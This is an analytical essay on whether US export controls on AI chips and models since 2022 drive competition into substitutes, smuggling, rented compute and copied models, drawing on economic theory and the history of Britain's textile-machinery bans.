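# Do controls on advanced AI push competition into substitutes and grey markets?

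## What is controlled, and where competition could go instead

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or know-how go to a foreign country or person. The United States has applied them to AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep the most powerful ones out of China, and in June 2026 it extended them to two AI models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most of the rules and issues the licences.

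How well controls on advanced AI work depends on how the people they shut out respond. Critics say the controls push competition into rival products, smuggling and freely copied models, so the controlling country loses sales and gains little. Defenders reply that these alternatives are slow and expensive, and make up for only a small part of what the controls block. Both sides can cite real cases, and much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things.

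### What an advanced model needs

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends on chips, the machines that make them, and skilled people. Once trained, the model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has that file can run it.

Chips have drawn the most regulation. Training and running a model consist largely of multiplying matrices, and graphics processing units (GPUs) suit that work because they do many multiplications at once, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* US rules classify these chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and researchers often measure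 mixed stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents.

The United States can attempt such a policy because there are few alternatives to its chips. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, reports that US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 percent. Trade lawyers would call this low foreign availability, meaning that suppliers not bound by the control have little of comparable quality to sell. The United States cannot restrict chipmaking machines alone, because it contributes 41 percent of the value added in that industry, while Europe and Japan contribute 24 percent each. Since 2022, US officials have therefore worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict what Chinese chipmakers can buy.

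Computing power is one of the few scarce inputs left to control, because weights and people are harder to stop at a border. A developer that keeps its weights private normally runs the model on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet, and for years BIS did not treat that access as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 on which the whole cloud industry has relied. US law does treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and the 2022 rules also restrict Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China. But general talent requires no licence, and American Action Forum counts skilled people among China's advantages, along with data and manufacturing capacity.

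### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: BIS required licences for sales to China of chips that passed two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the rate at which chips exchange data. The same package covered machines and services for making advanced chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese buyers the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so fell outside the rule.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to fit beneath the new line.
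- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a second aim, to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.
- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence for China.
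- May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced its rescission and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this was a press release about a planned rescission. The text stayed on the books for another year and a half.
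- January 2026: BIS began to review sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, include independent testing on American soil and a cap: shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company sits. By the account in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close.
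- June 2026: On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a US developer, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, its own foreign employees included. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice and switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners for one of the two.
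- November 2026: A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for chips that will serve large amounts of rented computing power to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on grounds of diversion risk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same document finally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its category for model weights.

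The controls have not moved steadily in one direction. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the revised policy loosens them, shrinking the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They also found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every year and a half. At that pace, the old gap equalled nearly seven years of progress and the new one less than three.

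In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its blacklist to cover affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Four exits

A buyer who meets one of these controls has, broadly, four ways round it.

Substitution means turning to a different product, supplier or method because the controlled one is denied or may be denied. A Chinese laboratory can buy accelerators from Huawei, use a slower American chip that is still legal, or write software that gets more out of the hardware it has. A company that loses one American model can subscribe to another. None of these substitutes fully matches what it replaces. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think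 tank, reports an estimate that the H20 had about a sixth of the H200's power. Tang and Tran judge Huawei's chips to be behind the H200 in software, networking across large clusters and performance per watt.

In *diversion*, the buyer gets the controlled item itself, although the controlling state's law bars that buyer from having it. A front company may order servers for a data centre in a third country and then send them on to the barred buyer. Much of this overlaps with the grey market, which is trade outside the channels that the maker and the controlling state authorise. Such trade can be lawful in the buyer's country, since Chinese law, for example, does not enforce American licences.

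*Rented or indirect access.* A customer in Shanghai can rent time on chips that stay in Malaysia, for example. Tang and Tran called this the "path of least resistance" in early 2026, and described China-linked users who hid their identity behind intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had been exploiting such gaps "for years". The rule applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Tang and Tran had reported a worry that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, regulators may have to set any such threshold ten times lower to catch it. BIS partly addresses this by adding together data centres that operate as one linked system, but small rentals from unlinked operators would still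 seem to fall below the threshold.

A model can be copied without anyone shipping hardware. Its developer may publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can run. A rival may use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. Or someone may steal the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend open-weight models to smaller countries as a hedge against another American cut-off, and observe that Chinese companies now lead in releasing them. But a copy still needs chips to run on, and serving a large model to millions of users takes a great many.

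These channels also affect one another. Tang and Tran expect that stricter rules on cloud access would send some customers back to buying hardware, putting more pressure on smuggling routes, and that freer H200 sales would reduce demand for rented machines. Anyone who studies only one channel can therefore mistake a shift between channels for the success or failure of the controls.

### Three claims

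Arguments about all this tend to run three claims together.

One claim is only that activity moves. This is almost certainly true, and American regulators accept it in their rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the 2023 revision with the A800 and H800 chips in mind, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose of the November rule as stopping circumvention through data centres in third countries. Because a single smuggled server is enough to prove the claim, proving it settles little.

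A much stronger claim is that movement into substitutes and grey markets cancels most of the control's effect. Supporting it requires figures for both how much moved and how much the control held back, in the same units and over the same period. Prosecutions and news reports rarely include the second figure.

The strongest claim is that the controlling state ends up worse off than with no control. Figures alone cannot settle this, because the comparison is between unlike things: lost sales, a rival industry that grows behind the barrier and less knowledge of what foreign laboratories are doing, against whatever a delay is worth to national security. Tang and Tran warn of one such cost, that additional conditions may "compress the period of interdependence that gives those controls leverage". The value of a control also depends on when the delay falls and how much the blocked goods matter,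 so a control that leaks badly could still be worth having and one that leaks very little could be a mistake. American Action Forum expects controls to slow China rather than stop it, which allows for a good deal of leakage without implying that the policy backfires.

### Offset, and a worked example

The claim about cancellation needs a measure. Offset is the share of what a control denies that the target regains through substitution, diversion, rented access or copying that the control itself induced:

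offset = capacity regained because of the control ÷ capacity the control denied

In a hypothetical case, a control blocks 100 units of computing power that a country's firms would otherwise have bought in a year. The firms smuggle in 30 units, get 20 from extra domestic output and rent 15 abroad. They have regained 65 of the 100 units, so the offset is 65 percent, and a critic can fairly say that most of the control's effect has gone.

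If domestic factories would have made 15 of those 20 extra units anyway, under plans made before the control, only 5 count as a response to it.

| Channel | Units gained | Would have come anyway | Induced by the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Domestic output | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Renting abroad | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 15 | 50 |

The offset drops to 50 percent, but the country has exactly as many chips as before, and a customs officer or satellite analyst would see no difference.

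The denominator is just as open to dispute. If the target's own government would have kept out 20 of the 100 units for its own reasons, the control denied only 80, and regaining 50 units is an offset of 62.5 percent.

Offset does not account for price, so a smuggled chip bought at double the list price counts the same as one bought legally at list price, although the buyer's budget goes half as far. It also does not account for quality unless the analyst first converts everything into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and even that conversion hides differences in software and networking. Offset also changes over time. Smuggling can start within weeks, whereas a chip factory takes years to build, so the offset from the same control might be 50 percent in its second year and over 100 percent in its tenth if the industry that arose in response keeps growing. It could also fall if enforcement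 improves or if the blocked product advances faster than its replacements.

### The counterfactual problem

All of this depends on what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. That is unusually hard to reconstruct for China, because its drive for self-sufficiency in chips began well before the AI controls. The Chinese government set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, made chips a priority. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a data-centre AI chip, in 2019, three years before the first of the rules listed above. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of Huawei's present output to the October 2022 controls.

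Some of this is still due to the controls, because they gave Chinese chipmakers many customers who had no other supplier, which a plan on paper does not do. How much to attribute to the controls also depends on the baseline. The United States cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and those measures presumably created some of the urgency that existed by 2022. That urgency counts as background if the baseline is no AI chip controls, but part of it counts as induced if the baseline is no American technology controls of any kind.

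If the controls had caused China's push for domestic technology, loosening them in 2026 might have weakened it. The push did not weaken, at least at first. Tang and Tran saw no sign that H200 licences were altering it, and Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported analysts' view that the Chinese government would allow some purchases to ease a shortage while it stayed focused on self-sufficiency. The controls may never have mattered much to the push. Or they may have mattered a great deal, with an effect that has lasted, because a buyer who has lost a supplier once and sees licence policy change from year to year has good reason to keep building a replacement after the supplier returns. The events of 2026 fit both readings, which imply very different offsets.

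The same events make it harder to measure what the controls keep from China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, says that by November 2026 the Chinese government was itself restricting imports of H200s that the United States had agreed to license. The American controls were therefore not the reason Chinese firms went without those chips.

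## Economic theory: when a ban creates replacements and illicit trade

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so economic theory is useful because it can suggest which responses to expect from a ban, and under what conditions. Economists developed most of the relevant theories to explain other markets, such as those for drugs, apples, labour and payment systems. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of chip controls is about how easily buyers can replace the chips they can no longer get.

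### The price of a smuggled good

A ban makes a good more expensive to supply, and buyers then decide how much of it they still want. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, modelled this with illegal drugs as their example. Suppliers in the model compete freely, so the price settles at the cost of supplying one unit, including the costs of breaking the law:

price = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

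Here c is what the good would cost if it were legal, and A is what a supplier spends per unit on avoiding detection. F is the penalty per unit when the authorities catch a shipment, and θ is the odds that they catch it. (A one-in-five chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.)

Suppose a good costs 100 to supply legally. A smuggler spends another 8 per unit on front companies and false papers, loses one shipment in five, and pays a fine of 60 per unit on each lost shipment. For every unit delivered, the smuggler ships 1.25 units and loses 0.25. The price is therefore 108 × 1.25 + 60 × 0.25 = 150, so the ban raises the price by half. Lost goods account for 27 of the extra 50, more than the fines (15) and the precautions (8) together.

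What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant, a 50 percent price rise multiplies the quantity by 1.5 to the power of minus the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Change in quantity | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | +22% |
| 1.5 | −46% | −18% |

When demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1), tougher enforcement reduces consumption but draws more money into the illicit trade. Competing suppliers make no profit on average, so all of that money goes into producing, smuggling and hiding the good. Becker and colleagues count this spending as waste and conclude that a war on drugs makes sense only if drug use does a great deal of harm to others.

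Their welfare argument does not fully carry over to export controls. In a drug war, one society bears all the costs, whereas a foreign buyer pays most of the smuggler's premium on a chip, and the controlling government may welcome that. A control can work even while the black market grows in dollar value, since the buyers in the first row spend 22 percent more and get 18 percent less.

It is also compatible with a control that works badly. If a ban denies 100 units and smugglers supply 82 of them, as they would at an elasticity of 0.5, the offset is 82 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, it is 54 percent. To hold smuggling to 50 units, enforcement would have to quadruple the price at the lower elasticity, but raise it by only about 59 percent at the higher one.

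All these figures assume that smugglers can expand without their cost per chip rising, which is doubtful for AI chips. A few cards fit in a suitcase, but a cluster of ten thousand needs a building, a power supply, fast networking and people to repair it, and someone has to hide all of that from the manufacturer. If the cost per chip rises with the size of the order, fewer chips get through than the simple model implies, and the largest users are affected most.

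For drugs, Becker and colleagues report demand elasticity estimates of around one-half, with a wide spread. Demand for AI chips could easily differ, and Nvidia's market power is a reason to think it does. A monopolist raises its price until demand becomes elastic, because while demand is inelastic it can earn more by charging more and selling less. Nvidia has only a few rivals, so demand at its list prices is probably elastic if it sets them to maximize profit. In a shortage it may charge less than that to keep its customers, and then demand could stay inelastic up to a much higher price.

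Elasticity also depends on the available substitutes. A laboratory will pay a smuggler's price for an Nvidia chip if it has no usable alternative, but not if it can switch cheaply to a Huawei chip. Good substitutes therefore shrink the grey market and enlarge the rival industry. A booming black market and an easy switch to Chinese chips, which some critics predict together, each make the other less likely, at least for the same buyers in the same year. Over a longer period both could happen in turn, with smuggling supplying buyers while domestic factories are built.

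Enforcement also changes who sells the banned product. When the United States banned alcohol, most of the legal brewers and distillers left the business, and people who were better at evading or bribing the police took over. These new sellers were presumably worse at making alcohol, since they had not dominated the trade when it was legal.

Becker and colleagues argue that enforcers should concentrate on marginal suppliers, who tend to be small, young and financially weak, because their costs set the market price. Harassing a large, efficient smuggler mostly reduces its profits. That advice depends on the large smuggler staying in business. If an arrest removes the only network able to move thousands of servers, supply shrinks, and targeting the largest smuggler looks sensible.

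Their most awkward result for supporters of bans is that a tax can keep consumption about as low as a ban does while also raising revenue. If enforcement has pushed the illicit price to 150, a government could instead allow legal sales with a tax of 49. Legal sellers would then charge 149 and put the smugglers out of business. But a tax on chips would let anyone who can pay buy them, including buyers the control exists to exclude, such as an army.

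### Why smugglers might favour the best chips

In 1964 the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen noticed that a fixed charge per item makes the better version of a good cheaper relative to the worse one. *Shipping the Good Apples Out?* (Hummels and Skiba, 2003) gives an example. If a good version costs 5 and a poor one costs 1, a shipping charge of 1 on each raises the prices to 6 and 2, so the price ratio falls from 5 to 3. Distant buyers will then choose more of the good version than buyers near the producer. If the prices start close together, at 1.2 and 1, the same charge has little effect on the ratio.

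The effect disappears if the charge is proportional to the item's value, as a percentage tariff is, and reverses if the charge rises faster than value. Hummels and Skiba tested this on the 1994 imports of six countries in the Americas, in more than 5,000 product categories. Doubling the shipping cost raised the average price of the goods, excluding shipping, by 80 to 141 percent, and higher tariffs lowered it, as the theory predicts. *A Test of the Alchian-Allen Conjecture with Transaction-level Trade Data* found the same pattern in Kosovo's import records.

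Both tests concern lawful trade, but Prohibition provides an example of illicit trade. Thornton (1991), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used retail prices that the economist Irving Fisher had quoted in defence of Prohibition. By those figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and the price of spirits by only 270 percent. Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban. Spirits had an advantage in the illicit market because a bottle of whiskey is about as hard to hide as a bottle of beer but contains far more alcohol.

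In the formula for the smuggler's price, precautions and fines would have this effect on chips because they are the same for each chip. For example, if an older chip costs $10,000 and a top one costs $40,000, with $2,000 of precautions per chip, a fine of $8,000 and odds of 0.25, their smuggled prices are $17,000 and $54,500. The top chip then costs 3.2 times as much as the older one instead of 4 times. The loss of seized goods alone would leave the ratio at 4 because it is proportional to value.

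Enforcers can counteract this by searching harder for the best chips. If the probability that the top chip is seized doubles to 0.5, its price rises to $67,000 and the ratio returns to 3.9. The newest hardware may also be harder to smuggle, since much of it comes in large liquid-cooled racks that are harder to hide than a single card. But where smugglers favour the best chips, anyone who counts chips and ignores their performance will underestimate how much computing capacity was smuggled.

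### What scarcity does to invention

Smugglers trade in existing products, but over a few years a shortage can also change what people invent. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", and the historian H. J. Habakkuk later argued that scarce labour had made nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanise faster than British ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same possibility for chip controls. Its list of their potential side effects includes faster progress in algorithms through "constraints breeding creativity" and a shift to Chinese chips.

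It is plausible that controls on advanced AI push competition into substitutes and grey markets, but only under certain conditions. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two effects that influence which inputs people choose to improve. The price effect favours scarce inputs, because they are expensive and it is worthwhile to get more out of them. The market size effect favours abundant inputs, because they have more users who will buy an improvement.

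The balance between these forces depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users replace one input with another when relative prices change. Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives the long-run result:

technology for input H ÷ technology for input L is proportional to (supply of H ÷ supply of L)^(σ − 1)

Suppose a control halves the supply of American chips. Chips and researchers are hard to exchange for one another, so σ for that pair might be 0.5. Then the ratio changes by a factor of (1/2)^(−0.5), or 1.41, and effort shifts towards getting more out of each chip. American and Chinese chips are much closer substitutes. With σ at 2 the factor is 1/2, and engineers move away from improving software for American chips and towards software for Chinese ones. So a single shortage could plausibly produce both of the responses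 that critics describe. (These values of σ are only illustrations.)

That formula covers the direction of research, but not the overall amount of progress. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Acemoglu found that labour scarcity encourages technological advance if new technology reduces the value of an extra worker, as when machines take over workers' tasks. Scarcity discourages advance if new technology makes an extra worker more valuable, as it does in most standard growth models.

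The same test applies to chips. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer a fixed number of questions a day needs fewer chips when its software improves, so a shortage gives it a strong reason to improve the software. But a laboratory racing to build the most capable model wants more chips when its software improves, because each chip becomes more productive. A shortage makes better software less valuable to the laboratory because it has less hardware to run it on. Controls might therefore lead everyday AI services to use chips much more efficiently while slowing work at the frontier.

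Acemoglu also gives a reason to doubt that scarcity benefits those it affects. If competing firms have already chosen the technology that suits them best, a small change in that choice gains them nothing, and they are left with the direct loss from the shortage. A ban can therefore help its target only if something was already keeping firms from a better choice. The obvious candidate is knowledge that leaks to rivals. A Chinese company that debugs software for Huawei's chips helps every later user but is paid by none of them, so before the controls each company had good reason to stay with Nvidia and leave that work to others.

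The market size effect also applies to the controlling country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that controls can cut American firms off from customers and the revenue that funds their research. The size of the loss depends on whether firms can sell to other customers instead. Woodward and Rogoyski describe AI chips as in short supply, and a company that can sell its whole output elsewhere loses little from one closed market, at least while the shortage lasts.

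### Power over those who still have access

Governments also react to bans that have not yet reached them. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions suited to using it, can cut adversaries off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it lacked the institutions to shut other states out of the internet.

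Farrell restricts the idea to cases where the target has no good alternative. In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023), he said that if Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese firms would complain, pay more and buy elsewhere. AI chips look much harder to replace. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

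A state that uses a chokepoint may lose some of its information about rivals. For example, a Chinese laboratory that switches from renting American-owned computers to training on Huawei hardware in Shenzhen no longer leaves records of that work with an American company.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) formalise the argument in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They define a dominant country's power over a foreign firm as how much more the firm earns with access to the dominant country's product than without it. Governments first set policy for their own firms. The dominant country then makes its demands, and each firm complies or loses access. Because governments expect these demands, they try to increase what their firms could earn without access, mostly by subsidising a home alternative.

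In the simplest version of the model, the dominant country takes the whole gap. Other governments then gain nothing from the connection, and each does best by barring its firms from the dominant country's product altogether. Everyone ends up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defence against it. Clayton and colleagues treat complete separation as an extreme case but expect a general tendency towards it.

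The model is about payment systems, and its dominant country threatens to cut others off to win concessions. The United States has already cut China off from the best chips, so the theory best fits countries that still have access but are unsure how long they will keep it. The theory also implies that an American export ban can help China build its own industry. A government that wants a home industry has to stop its firms from buying the better foreign product, which is unpopular and expensive. An American ban keeps those firms from buying it, so the Chinese government doesn't have to. On this reading, China's own restrictions on licensed H200s would continue the same policy.

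A related paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), explains why this could matter so much. Some technologies become more attractive as more firms adopt them, and the paper gives Huawei's network equipment as an example. When a large country presses firms one by one to drop such a technology, each departure makes it less useful to the firms that remain. If the competing American product were banned, the same process would run in the other direction, because each firm that moves to the Chinese platform brings programmers, bug reports and spare parts that make the move easier for the next one.

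A dominant country's power over buyers rises steeply as its market share nears 100 percent. Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 95 percent of an input gives much more power than controlling 85 percent. In the standard constant-elasticity formula, losing a supplier with a share s of spending multiplies the cost of the input by (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 3, a cut-off raises that cost about 4.5-fold when the share is 95 percent and about 2.6-fold when it is 85 percent. A fairly small alternative supplier therefore removes much of the threat, and the dominant country can lose considerable leverage while its sales are still strong.

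Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can gain power by making a binding commitment to use less of it, since other governments then have less reason to build alternatives. Since 2022, the United States has changed the thresholds, country lists and exemptions in its chip policy almost every year instead of making such a commitment.

A state that wants an alternative may be unable to build one. Woodward and Rogoyski find that building a national frontier model is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states, because the cost of frontier models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year and two countries hold about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. Some states may retaliate instead. Farrell and Newman observed more recently in Foreign Affairs that other countries, starting with China, have begun to use their own chokepoints against the United States.

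### When denial mainly slows the target

Defenders of controls can accept most of this theory and still expect the controls to work. Their argument depends on the restricted input being a complement to the target's other strengths, meaning that the target's engineers, data and electricity achieve less without it.

Computing power has looked like such an input for some time. Belfield notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 times more computation to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, and assumes that computation will continue to drive much of the progress in AI. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed this. This caveat matters, but better algorithms do not automatically help the side with fewer chips. If a Chinese laboratory halves the computation a task requires and publishes the method, an American laboratory with ten times the chips can use it too and keeps its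 tenfold advantage. Methods developed under scarcity close the gap only if they stay secret, work better on small clusters or lead to a level of ability beyond which extra computation adds little.

Economies of scale are a second reason to expect delay. Clayton and colleagues emphasise that they make a dominant product efficient and its rivals poor substitutes. A country that loses access therefore has to start with an inferior version. In manufacturing, learning by doing adds to the difficulty, because producers cut costs and defects as they gain experience. If unit costs fall by 20 percent each time total past output doubles, a chipmaker that has produced one-eighth as many chips as the leader is three doublings behind, and its unit costs are nearly twice as high (1 ÷ 0.8³).

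Learning by doing can help either the country imposing a control or the country it targets, depending on what the control covers. A ban on finished chips sends customers to the target country's own chipmakers, so their output and experience grow faster. A ban on chipmaking machines limits how much those chipmakers can produce, regardless of demand. The United States has imposed both on China, so Chinese chipmakers have plenty of willing customers but struggle to supply them. They will gain experience slowly if the machine controls hold, but if they can get the machines anyway, the chip controls may have helped the Chinese industry considerably.

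Even then, the controlling government might be satisfied, because it may only want to gain time. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a country cannot build a replacement in the medium run after a cut-off, so it must have prepared one beforehand. A sudden ban should therefore hurt an unprepared country badly for some years, whereas controls that tighten gradually give it time to prepare. Suppose a ban initially sets a rival back two years, and the industry it prompts makes up the whole delay by the eighth year. If the most dangerous or most valuable uses of AI arrive before then, the ban was probably worthwhile.

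It is hard to know when that period is and to do something useful with it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* asks whether a short technological lead is worth abandoning safety oversight. The paper is about domestic regulation, but the same doubt applies to controls, because a two-year lead is worth much less to a government that has no plan for using it.

### What the theories predict

| Idea | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
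|---|---|---|
| Inelastic demand sustains smuggling | As enforcement tightens, smuggled chips cost more, volumes fall little and total spending rises | Spending on smuggled chips falls as their price rises |
| Fixed smuggling costs favour top chips | The smuggled mix is richer in top chips than lawful sales would have been | The mix is the same, or leans towards older chips |
| Scarcity redirects invention | Research on chip-saving methods and Chinese hardware speeds up after a control, beyond its earlier trend | The earlier trend continues unchanged |
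| The threat of denial creates alternatives | Countries that still have access start paying for replacements after others lose it | They go on buying as before |
| Chips are a complement, so denial slows the target | Restricted laboratories fall further behind at the frontier, even as they become more efficient | They close the gap with far less computing power |
| Scale and learning protect the leader | Chinese chips stay well behind in cost and quality while the machine controls hold | The gap narrows quickly despite those controls |

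## Historical controls on machines, materials and skilled workers

Controls on AI chips are only four years old, so their long-run effects have yet to appear. Some older controls have already ended. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its textile machines, and the people who understood them, in the country. During the Cold War the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and since the 1950s they have tried to stop other countries from obtaining the centrifuges that enrich uranium. All of these controls leaked, but recipients varied widely in how well they used what they got.

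### Britain's textile machines, 1695–1843

In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy (1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. The earliest covered frames for knitting silk stockings. A law of 1749 made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad, and an Irish law of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for anyone who recruited textile workers to emigrate. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 but kept control of machinery exports until 1843, in the later years through licences from the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce.

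The best-known leak came through Samuel Slater, who had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water frame, a machine that spun cotton continuously. According to the National Park Service's *Lowell Handbook Early American Manufacturing*, he memorised the design, passed himself off as a farmer and sailed to America, where he started the country's first permanent cotton-spinning mill in December 1790. Jeremy notes that Slater decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded another machine builder. Arkwright had patented the frame in 1769, so the United States lagged by 21 years, though the War of Independence took up eight of them.

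A machine was worth much less without a mechanic who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule, a newer machine that made finer thread, reached Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague could not put it together, although he had built the city's first known spinning jenny (a simpler, hand-powered machine) about eight years earlier. When a parliamentary committee asked in 1824 what foreigners would need to copy a machine, London engineers thought that French workshops could manage with drawings from an encyclopaedia. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that copying required a full-size machine and that even a model would not be enough. Jeremy suspects that the Londoners were too optimistic, because they had built little textile machinery themselves. People carried knowledge that drawings left out, as Qian Xuesen did when he took American rocket expertise to China in 1955.

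Customs officers had little chance of stopping the machines. They told the same committee that they could hardly distinguish banned exports from legal ones, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Mark Philips, a member of Parliament for Manchester, described two exporters in the debate of February 1841, printed in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*. One shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters" and boasted about it. The other, refused a licence by the Board of Trade, replied that the machine would leave the country within a day anyway. Smugglers also sent machines out in pieces. If officers seized some of the parts, they were of no use to anyone else, so the owners often bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them.

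Smugglers charged a premium of 40 to 50 percent for bulky machinery, 10 to 25 percent for small machinery and about 25 percent for a complete cotton mill, according to a machine-makers' pamphlet that Philips quoted. By 1841, however, the machine-makers said that they could no longer sell many parts abroad this way, because workshops on the Continent now charged less than the price of an English machine plus the smuggler's premium.

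Emigrants had helped to build those workshops. One was William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who founded a machine-building business with his sons in what is now Belgium. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* cites him as an example of the skilled workers who left Britain illegally. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year, according to figures William Gladstone gave as President of the Board of Trade when he moved the repeal of the ban in August 1843 (Hansard).

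British policy also equipped these rivals. After 1824 workers could leave, and exporters could ship most machine tools freely. These included lathes and planing machines up to thirty feet long, whose only purpose was to make other machines. Where a licence was still needed, the Board of Trade tended to grant it for heavy machinery and refuse it for light and ingenious devices. Emerson Tennent, an MP for Belfast, had heard that officials in practice looked at the diameter of a screw. He compared the policy to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. American chip policy has avoided the worst of this mistake, since it restricts the machines that make chips as well as the chips.

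Britain relaxed the ban in stages, which gives some evidence of whether the ban had created its competitors. By 1843 manufacturers could get licences to export cotton machinery but not flax machinery. Machine-makers from Lancashire and Leeds reported that Zurich had since stopped making cotton machinery, while its flax spinners still planned to order from France and Belgium. Belgian machine-makers complained, through their government's minister, that English machines were displacing theirs. So at least part of the foreign industry seems to have depended on the ban. By contrast, China's drive for its own chips did not weaken at first when the United States loosened its rules in 2026.

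These witnesses wanted repeal, and their arguments were not quite consistent. They said that the law stopped almost nothing, but the same deputation predicted that Lancashire would get at least £300,000 of orders with repeal and no more than a tenth of that without it. Another member of Parliament described a £100,000 order that went abroad because a manufacturer could not be sure of a licence. If smuggling had been as easy as they said, repeal could hardly have multiplied their sales by ten. Nobody had measured the smuggling, but one supporter of repeal guessed that it took out twice as much machinery as the £500,000 that had passed through customs in the previous year.

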